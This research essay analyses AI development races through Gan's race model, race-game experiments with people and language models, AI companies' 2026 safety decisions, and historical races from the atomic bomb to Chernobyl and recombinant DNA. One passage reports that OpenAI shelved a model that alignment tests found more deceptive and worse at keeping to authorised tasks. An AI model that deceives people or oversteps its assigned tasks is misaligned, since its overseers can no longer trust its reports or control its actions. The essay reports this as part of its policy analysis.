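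### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

*Racing to Ruin* separates two reasons the firms go too far, which are that they want to win customers and that each ignores its rival's losses. The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, and most of the important ones come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, three companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way. Gan assumes that they put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the competition so that none of them wants to change that share.

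So the 18 months are an assumption. The model's contribution is its comparison with a rule that sets one pace for all three companies to maximise their combined payoff. That rule would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Delay helps because safety knowledge grows with time, so the companies have more of it when they reach each level of capability.

A company accepts another month of delay if this reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Acting alone, a company requires a reduction of at least:

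Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly loss from waiting for the gains, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the required reduction totals about 8.3% a month. Waiting accounts for 0.25 points of this, and shared harm adds 0.5 because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5 points come from the contest. The common rule requires a reduction of only 0.25%, since no company falls behind when all of them slow down together.

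| Case | Computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Without shared harm | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after shared harm has already been removed lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every advantage of speed, including a better chance of winning.

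The contest explains 65% of the gap, averaged over both orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% and shared harm explains most of the gap.

In this model, a smaller prize makes catastrophe less likely. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and κ stays the same, racing companies put 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. More rivals make catastrophe more likely, with a 53% chance when two companies race and an 81% chance when four or five do.

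Gan also finds that racing companies go faster in response to safety work, which undoes some of its benefit. If every company has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance would be 4%. For this reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to slow the race. One company slowing down alone also achieves little. If it adopts the common-rule pace, the others slow down only partly and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

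The exact numbers deserve little weight. A shared rule that puts 0.06% of computing power into capability research would almost halt that research, and no company or government has proposed this. If the rule could delay AI by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and shared harm are enough to make the companies go at least as fast as Gan assumes, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%.

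The conclusion also depends on the assumption that waiting produces safety knowledge. Without that assumption, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow development. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to make advanced AI safe only by building it could accept Gan's algebra and still reject the conclusion.

### If every company published its research

Gan finds that if every company published all its capability findings immediately, companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. They would all share the same frontier, so none could get ahead.

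Making research public would also stop shared harm from distorting the companies' choices. A company doing private research gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger. If the research were public, the same work would advance the whole industry, but only a third as far as it would have advanced the company's private frontier. The benefit and the danger would be reduced in the same proportion, so the company would make the same trade-off as under a common rule.

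Gan calls this an ideal case. A delay before publication or research that companies kept secret would restore part of the head start. The model also counts only failures and loss of control, so it leaves out the possibility that published findings help people misuse AI.

### When the rivals are states

Replacing the firms in these models with states has several effects, and they don't all push in the same direction.

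A government should lose more in a catastrophe than a firm would. In Gan's model, a company loses everything it has at stake. If a state lost twice as much, it would accept a month of delay for roughly half the reduction in danger that a company would require. But first place may matter more to a state. For two racers that care only about winning, Gan's formula gives 8.0% a month, almost the same as for the three companies.

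A government can set a common pace for its own laboratories, but nobody can impose a common pace on two governments. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but the common rule would delay the American companies by 51 months, and Chinese models are only about six to eight months behind. Unless China also slowed down, it would probably take the lead long before the 69 months were over.

Open publication has the same problem. If American laboratories published everything, Chinese laboratories could use it, and the United States would lose the lead its officials want to protect. If American laboratories shared findings only with each other, they would stop racing among themselves but could still race against China. Publication would slow both countries only if each published all its frontier research at once, including any with military uses.

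States may also find it harder to rely on each other's restraint. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* depends on firms stopping permanently and visibly, but a government can restart a programme or hide one. Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit no longer holds if firms can resume. Threats to resume could then prolong a race or persuade both sides to stop earlier.

Neither the United States nor China has to account for the harm to countries outside the race. Even a rule that maximised their combined payoff would leave out losses in Brazil or Kenya, so the pace it set could still be too fast for the world as a whole.

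### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 340 people play an online game in pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

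The winner could still lose all their earnings, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% level and 56% of the time at the other two. At the 90% level, a winner who had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

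Domingos and Han found no effect in the tests they had planned in advance. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. Looking further, they found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

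Every player had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether rivalry made people less careful. To find out, researchers would need a group that played alone, or one in which second place also won something. The game also had no shared harm, since the setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. The rules and prizes were the same for all of them, so incentives alone don't determine how careful a player is. In the models tested with different instructions, the rate was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the prompt described a keen risk-taker than when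 it described a very cautious player.

People did not follow the theory closely. At its main settings, the evolutionary model for this game predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and only 2% when it is 90%. Real players hardly changed their behaviour between 60% and 90%. The formal models may therefore overestimate how sharply people respond to changes in risk.

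Pham and colleagues also ran games with three to five players, and adding players did not consistently lead to more unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more rivals. It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

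### What the companies did in 2026

Leading developers have described their situation as a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Nobody was offering a pause, so these remarks committed neither man to anything and are weak evidence of what either company would do.

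In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited the decision in a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported that November in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The decision fits the theory, because a company that pauses regardless of what others do could fall behind in a race. But it changed what Anthropic had promised and may not have changed how carefully it worked. If Anthropic later went ahead with a model that the old commitments would have stopped, and did so because of a competitor, that would be evidence of cutting corners.

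OpenAI's conduct in September suggests the opposite. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

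The case shows that a company under heavy competition will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. Competition may still have had an effect, since OpenAI might have tested the successor for longer without rivals. Commercial motives could also explain the decision. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so a company has a reason to fix such faults even in a race.

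In late November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

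Anthropic held back alone, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. It was also in a good position to wait. That month the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 as the best public model, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay fits the idea that a leader can more easily be careful, but one case can't establish it.

The training delay probably had a small effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The companies' closest competitors were also mostly American, so these decisions are weak evidence about pressure from China. The training delay would be better evidence about rivalry if Anthropic cut it short after a competitor's release, or extended it after a competitor agreed to wait.

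## What earlier technology races show

Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in a future AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Earlier races give some idea of how governments weighed danger against delay. Useful points of comparison are how much more the winner seemed likely to gain than the loser, whether that gain was economic or military, which safety step people skipped or kept, and whether they did so because of a rival.

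### The atomic bomb

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb saw the gap between winning and losing the race as about as wide as it could be, because they expected Hitler to use a monopoly on the weapon for conquest. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on misjudged rivals.

But Germany had dropped out before the Americans did most of their work. In June 1942 it decided against a full-scale programme, partly because a bomb would take three or four years and use materials and workers the rest of the arms industry needed. American officials still believed the German project was well ahead, Houghton writes, until their intelligence services found otherwise in 1944. That November the head of the mission sent to investigate concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon,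 according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

The American work went on. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat explains why he left the project in December 1944 and why others stayed. The most common reason they gave him was that they wanted to see whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

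Rotblat was writing some 40 years later and does not vouch for Groves' exact words. Other evidence suggests that Germany was no longer the main concern. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, officials had discussed Germany as the first target and apparently rejected it by May 1943, without telling the scientists. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for a first strike on Japan.

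The project began partly out of fear of a rival, but it continued after that rival was gone. By late 1944 the United States had the factories, and it also had another enemy to defeat and a likely future rival.

How long a plant lets used reactor fuel cool is a safety step that can be tracked over time. Hanford, the plant in Washington state that made plutonium for the bombs, had to dissolve this fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so waiting long enough avoids most of the release. About 70% of the iodine remains after four days and less than a millionth after six months.

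Hanford at first let its irradiated fuel cool for only a few days because plutonium was urgently needed, according to a National Academies committee that reviewed estimates of the plant's radioactive releases. About 685,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped between 1944 and 1947. The plant later extended cooling to about six months, and by around 1950 it was releasing very little.

Rivalry does not explain this pattern well. Hanford was still releasing large amounts of radioactive material after Germany and Japan had surrendered, when no other country had a bomb. It had become much more careful by about 1950, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. A more likely explanation is that the United States had very little plutonium at first and wanted every batch quickly. Cooling the fuel for longer before processing delays the first batch by six months, but after that the plant can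 process fuel as often as before, so the delay mattered little once there was a stockpile.

### Mayak and the 1957 explosion

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in the race to build an atomic bomb. It made its plutonium at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals. The historian Kate Brown describes operators rushing to make the first Soviet bomb cores and end the American monopoly, managers saving money on training and radiation monitoring, and security officials keeping workers ignorant of the dangers.

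The pressure continued after the first Soviet bomb. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, writes that Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and that 17,245 workers received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and 1958. The average worker's external dose was around 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*. In recent decades it has been at most 5 milligrays a year.

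*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* notes that Mayak's workers also received much larger doses than Hanford's, and attributes their exposure to inadequate knowledge of the materials. Two countries in the same race protected their workers very differently, so the race can't be the whole explanation. Hanford did less well at protecting its surroundings. In a review of Brown's book *Plutopia*, Physics World reports that each site released at least 200 million curies between the 1940s and the 1980s, about twice as much as the Chernobyl explosion.

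Mayak's best-known accident happened on 29 September 1957. *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) describes how it developed. Liquid waste from plutonium production heats itself, so the plant stored it in cooled steel tanks. In 1956 staff shut down a faulty cooler on one tank. Its design made repair impossible, and plant specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without the cooler. Over more than a year the water evaporated and left explosive salts, which a spark from a faulty instrument set off.

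The blast threw off a 160-ton concrete cover and spread radioactive material over an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages. Rabl writes that nobody had noticed the cooling failure, but Kabakchi and colleagues, in a more technical account, write that the staff knew about it and misjudged the danger.

Pressure to build bombs may explain why the plant left a tank uncooled, but neither account includes an order to put production ahead of the repair. By 1957 the Soviet Union also had atomic and hydrogen bombs, so it was no longer rushing to end the American monopoly. The design fault and the wrong calculation are better documented causes than the race.

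The rivalry did affect what people learned from the accident. The CIA clearly understood what had happened by 1960, but Rabl writes that the US government kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, Soran and Stillman's study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, rejected the claim that a waste accident had caused the contamination. The Soviet government admitted the explosion only in 1989, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. For three decades, people who stored similar waste elsewhere had no official account of what had gone wrong.

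### Rivals that were not racing

The German bomb was not the only imaginary competitor. *Are you really in a race?* describes three more from the Cold War:

- **Bombers.** In the mid-1950s American intelligence predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviet Union had 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever made 93.
- **Missiles.** In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet long-range missiles by 1961 at the latest. That year, a new estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about 40.
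- **Biological weapons.** The Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning them, and it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had actually ended its own programme.

The biological case also involved at least a risk of shared harm. Pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022).

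A race requires only that each side expects the other to gain, so a mistaken belief about a rival's gains can have the same effect as a correct one. Rivals sometimes encourage such mistakes. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". AI developers also have reasons to exaggerate, because impressive results attract customers. For example, DeepSeek's own figures implied a much shorter lag than CAISI's tests did.

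The essay estimates that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the supposed missile gap brought long-range missiles forward by about five years. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build a bomb. A list of false alarms shows that states can race when no rival is racing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

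### Two fatal accidents in the Moon race

The main prize in the race to the Moon was prestige, and most of it would go to whoever landed first. In May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy set the goal of a landing by the end of the decade. Both countries' space programs had fatal accidents in early 1967.

On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three American astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, during a test on the launch pad. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the official inquiry by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, describes a sealed cabin that held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material. The fire used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds, but the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. It also opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, and no fire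 or medical team was standing by.

The committee blamed complacency after years of successful work with pure oxygen and did not name the schedule as a cause. According to the history *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's own review board concluded that the team had neglected "mundane but equally vital" questions of crew safety. Some of the dangerous choices were meant to avoid other risks. The hatch was slow to open, for example, because a quick-opening one might have opened by accident in space. Within days of the Apollo fire, another oxygen fire killed two airmen in an Air Force test chamber in Texas, which suggests that people outside Apollo also underestimated the danger.

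The one good piece of evidence for schedule pressure is in a footnote to the committee's report. In November 1967 NASA's head, James Webb, testified that some changes in the redesigned capsule used knowledge that NASA had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". Webb did not say that these changes would have prevented the fire. But an executive at General Electric had warned NASA about the danger of fires on the ground in September 1966, and three weeks before the fire NASA's medical director had complained about hazardous materials in the spacecraft.

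Webb blamed the schedule rather than the Soviet Union. The original deadline was largely a response to Soviet successes, but by 1967 it also served other purposes. The committee called it essential for managing such a large programme. A deadline set in response to a rival can therefore keep pushing people to hurry after they have stopped thinking about the rival.

After the fire, NASA accepted a delay of 17 or 18 months to the first crewed flight. It fitted a quick-opening hatch, restricted flammable materials and set up a flight safety office independent of the programme. The estimated cost of Apollo rose by $472 million, or about 2%. The committee supported the delay, and two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that a landing after 1969 would be no disaster. The United States was still racing when it made these changes, so competition did not rule out an expensive safety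 improvement, although NASA made it only after three astronauts had died.

The evidence that a rival mattered is stronger in the Soviet case. By April 1967 the Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, while NASA had completed ten crewed Gemini missions. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft. One spacecraft was destroyed on its way back, one exploded during an aborted launch and wrecked the pad, and one came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

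Most of the engineers recommended a crewed Soyuz flight, although the obvious next step was another uncrewed test. On 14 April, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft due to fly, according to The Space Review. At least three people objected to the launch at various stages, and the majority overruled them. Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April and died the next day when his parachutes failed and the capsule hit the ground at 144 km/h.

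The Space Review concludes that the decision to fly was ultimately a response to the American lead. But Soviet leaders also wanted a success in time for May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, and Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* mentions a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders in Czechoslovakia. These motives are hard to separate because the leaders wanted to impress both foreigners and their own citizens. The chief designer, Vasilii Mishin, said in 1990 that officials had always pressed his team to hurry. He denied that this had caused any errors, but he had a reason to deny it because he had approved the flight.

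Another test would probably have saved Komarov. According to the official investigation, which The Space Review summarises, the pressure difference between the cabin and the thin air outside squeezed the parachute's container and jammed the parachute inside. The earlier flights did not reveal this fault because they failed in other ways. In the third, air could pass through the hole in the capsule, so there was no pressure difference. Even the people who opposed the launch had not suspected the parachute, and at least four drop tests had not revealed the problem. A fully successful uncrewed flight would have tested the whole system under the right conditions.

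This resembles the follower's gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a state that is behind but still has a chance uses a technology before understanding it. Leaders can take such risks too, since the Apollo fire happened in the country that was ahead. In March, less than seven weeks before Komarov's death, General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that haste had caused the American deaths and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry.

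### Jet and supersonic airliners

The race in civil aviation was mainly commercial, although governments also wanted prestige. Britain's de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner, several years ahead of its American competitors. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets and made dozens of changes, but resumed flights on 23 March without knowing the cause. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

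Investigators then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin until the metal cracked. De Havilland had done a similar test on part of a cabin, which survived about 18,000 cycles. But the company had first put that same section under very high pressure, which strengthened the metal and made the result misleading. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights.

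The public inquiry found that de Havilland had followed what engineers then considered good practice. This kind of metal fatigue was poorly understood, so the original fault is weak evidence of cutting corners. The return to service in March is more suspicious, because each month the aircraft stayed grounded, the airline was losing money and the manufacturer was losing part of its lead. But BOAC might have made the same mistake without an American competitor.

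De Havilland gained little from being first. American manufacturers learned from the published findings on the Comet crashes, and Boeing's 707, which entered service in 1958, sold several times as many aircraft as the Comet. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, second place was worth more than first. Safety also helped sell aircraft, because passengers and airlines knew about crashes and could avoid the model involved. De Havilland had to redesign the Comet before airlines would use it widely again.

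A country can leave a technology race while its rivals continue, as the United States did with supersonic airliners. Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. Boeing planned a larger and faster aircraft than its competitors. Supporters warned that foreigners would take the market, but critics objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress cut off funding in March 1971.

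The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing 14 people. The Tu-144 carried passengers regularly only from November 1977 to June 1978. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it. The United States gave up very little by dropping out, and went on to sell large numbers of slower airliners.

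Congress's decision to stop the programme shows that "our rivals will get there first" can fail as an argument when legislators can examine the costs and doubt the size of the gains. It is not a clear case of a state choosing safety over speed, because Congress did not act mainly to prevent accidents.

### Soviet reactors before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type developed from Soviet plutonium reactors. The design was attractive because it was quick and cheap to build. Ordinary factories could make most of the parts, whereas the main alternative needed huge steel pressure vessels that few Soviet factories could produce. The first large RBMK started up near Leningrad in 1973.

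The design had serious weaknesses. If the cooling water boiled away, the nuclear reaction could speed up, and under some conditions the control rods briefly increased the reaction when operators inserted them to stop it. A 1983 test at another plant had revealed the problem with the rods, but the designers did not fix it in time or properly warn the operators at Chernobyl. The reactor also lacked the full containment building that was standard in the West.

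Managers accepted Chernobyl's fourth reactor on the last day of 1983, in time to meet that year's plan. It had not yet passed a test of whether its turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. Staff were attempting that test again when the reactor exploded.

There is little evidence that foreign rivalry led the Soviet Union to cut safety corners at its nuclear power stations. The country wanted electricity, and its stations did not compete with American ones for customers. Economic targets, cheap construction and secrecy explain more. The secrecy was partly a legacy of the weapons programme, so the Cold War may have had an indirect effect.

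Fallout from Chernobyl spread over much of Europe, so other countries shared the harm. Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that Soviet scientists had used land contaminated by the earlier disaster at Mayak to study how to clean soil and grow safe food, originally to prepare for nuclear war. This research helped them deal with the aftermath of Chernobyl, but it did not help them prevent the accident.

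### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists stopped some of their own work before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers generally complied.

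About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required special laboratories for the more dangerous experiments and banned some altogether.

The commercial promise was already visible. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and the patent eventually earned more than $250 million. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. Several groups were soon competing to make human insulin in bacteria.

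That competition did put pressure on the rules. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for insulin genes before the NIH had certified it. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Genentech legally sped up its work by building its insulin genes from chemicals, because the guidelines were more lenient on synthetic genes than on genes from human tissue. It succeeded in making insulin this way in 1978. The rules therefore redirected some of the competition towards a safer method.

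Conditions were unusually good for restraint. A few government agencies paid for most of the research, so a scientist who broke the rules could lose funding. The original pause lasted only months and left most biology untouched. The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. That could mean the precautions worked or the danger was small from the start.

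The Soviet biological weapons programme was growing in the same decade and used related science. Its planners believed that the United States was ahead in genetics, and they secretly developed weapons that a treaty banned. The biologists at Asilomar could read each other's papers and visit each other's laboratories, whereas the Soviet planners sought a military advantage and had little trust in what the Americans said. This is the closest these cases come to comparing one technology under different incentives, although the two groups also lived under very different governments.

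### How far these cases apply to AI

No earlier technology combines all the features of AI that matter for a race.

| Case | What it shares with AI | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Possible military advantage, secrecy and doubt about the rival's progress | Governments ran the work and had no customers |
| Moon race | National prestige and public "firsts" | The harm fell mainly on the crews |
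| Airliners | Private firms, government support and tests that can mislead | Each accident destroyed one aircraft, and investigators could find the cause |
| Soviet power reactors | Harm across borders and operators who did not fully understand the system | Little foreign competition |
| Recombinant DNA | Warnings from specialists and great commercial promise | Most researchers depended on a few public funders |

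The choice of cases may also exaggerate the danger of rivalry. People remember the Comet and Soyuz 1 because they ended in disaster. In a sample made up only of races, mainly ones with famous accidents, nearly every case will have both a rival and an accident, even if the rival made no difference. Chernobyl is a useful check because the accident happened without a foreign race behind it. A fair test would also include careful programmes that had rivals and careless ones that did not.

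Most of the cases in which people kept hurrying had military or prestige prizes, while the clearest examples of restraint come from civilian aviation and biology. The civilian work was also more open, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from competing for economic prizes and how much from the lack of secrecy. AI has both kinds of prize. A customer who wants a reliable chatbot may reward caution, while a defence ministry that buys a related system may keep its failures secret.

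Few accidents in earlier technology races threatened people all over the world. The main exceptions were false alarms of nuclear attack. *International Races for Risky Technologies* notes that American and Soviet warning systems produced several, and that the results could have been catastrophic for neutral countries too. After other accidents, governments could usually learn from what went wrong and carry on, as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire. They could not improve AI safety this way if the first serious accident were also a worldwide catastrophe.

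Historical comparisons can still be useful if nobody treats them as forecasts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers use the analogy to adapt ideas from nuclear strategy, warn against past mistakes and widen the range of policies people consider, including international control. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied security breaches in the Manhattan Project, cautions AI developers against delaying safety work in the expectation that their advances will stay secret.

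Tracking a single safety practice as a rival drew closer or fell behind would give better evidence. Hanford's cooling times allow a rough version of this, and they grew longer as the Soviet threat increased. AI companies could provide a similar record if they consistently published how long their safety tests lasted.

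## Whether economic competition weakens rules in other fields

Governments competed for factories, banks and head offices long before they competed over AI. Their record tests the fifth premise, that governments put growth ahead of safety rules, but only imperfectly, because these governments were mostly trying to attract companies rather than to beat a rival to an invention.

### How competition could lower a rule

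Suppose two countries, Arden and Brill, each have a factory-safety rule worth $4 billion a year to their own people. If Arden alone scraps its rule, companies move there from Brill, and Arden gains $6 billion a year at Brill's expense. After subtracting the lost benefits of the rule, Arden is $2 billion a year better off. Brill can win the companies back by scrapping its own rule. Both countries then have the business they started with, but neither has the rule, so each is $4 billion a year worse off than at the start.

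Economists call this process regulatory competition and its outcome a race to the bottom. The process is another prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on how much business would move. If only $3 billion of business would move, each country would lose more than it gained by scrapping the rule, so both would keep it.

Theory alone can't settle whether competition weakens or strengthens rules. Im and McLaren (2021) point out that labour rights transfer income from foreign companies to local workers, so a country that hosts more foreign companies has an extra reason to strengthen those rights. In a later paper, *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, they add that trade makes people richer and that richer people want better working conditions. In that model, every country sets stricter standards than it would without trade, although standards can weaken as more countries join the world economy.

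Competition might also keep governments from tightening rules, even if they don't weaken any. Researchers call this regulatory chill. It is harder to detect than a race to the bottom, because nobody can count the rules governments would otherwise have passed. It may be the greater concern for AI, where many of the rules people want don't exist yet.

### How competition could raise a rule

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite process, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers met them to keep selling in such a large market, and once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. Other states then copied California.

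It works best when the rule covers the product itself. A country can turn away a polluting car at the border, but it has much less control over the factory that made the car.

The economist Michael Porter went further and argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can push companies to innovate and so make them more competitive. The evidence is stronger for the effect on innovation than for the effect on competitiveness. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that when the cost of complying with environmental rules rose by 1% in an American industry, its research spending later rose by about 0.15%, but they found little sign that the industry produced more patents.

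### Pollution

If strict rules drive dirty industries abroad, countries with weak rules become "pollution havens". Levinson and Taylor (2008) looked for this in trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico, using data on 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the American industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the rise in net imports due to these costs equaled about 10% of the growth in trade over the period. Strict rules therefore moved some production abroad, but most of the growth in trade had other causes.

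Shapiro and Walker (2018) found that air pollution from American manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew, and that stricter regulation explained most of the fall. American trade with Mexico and China grew very quickly in those years, so the finding is a strong counterexample to the idea that open trade makes strict rules impossible.

Other studies of whether governments copy each other's environmental policies tend to find evidence consistent with a race to the bottom, according to a literature review in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, a 2011 draft by the economists Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati. But many of them cover only rich countries or American states. A link between neighbours' policies could also mean that governments tighten their rules together.

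Governments seem to be less careful when the harm falls on foreigners. Sigman (2002) found that rivers were more polluted just upstream of international borders than at similar places elsewhere. A country can behave this way even if it isn't competing with its downstream neighbour.

### Labour rights

*A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), the published version of that draft, provides the best-known evidence for a race to the bottom in labour rights. It covers 135 countries over 17 years. The draft covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and describes the results in more detail. It uses an index of 37 kinds of violation, such as limits on the right to strike. Davies and Vadlamannati tested whether each country's score followed the average score of the others, weighted towards larger economies.

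They estimate that if every other country's score fell by one point, a country's own score would fall by 0.41 points. If scores elsewhere fell by a typical amount (one standard deviation), its score would fall by 3.8%. Most of the effect was on enforcement, and the main analysis showed no clear effect on the laws themselves. The draft also reports that countries that had ratified two international labour conventions had better laws but worse enforcement. Governments may have kept good laws for show while letting companies break them.

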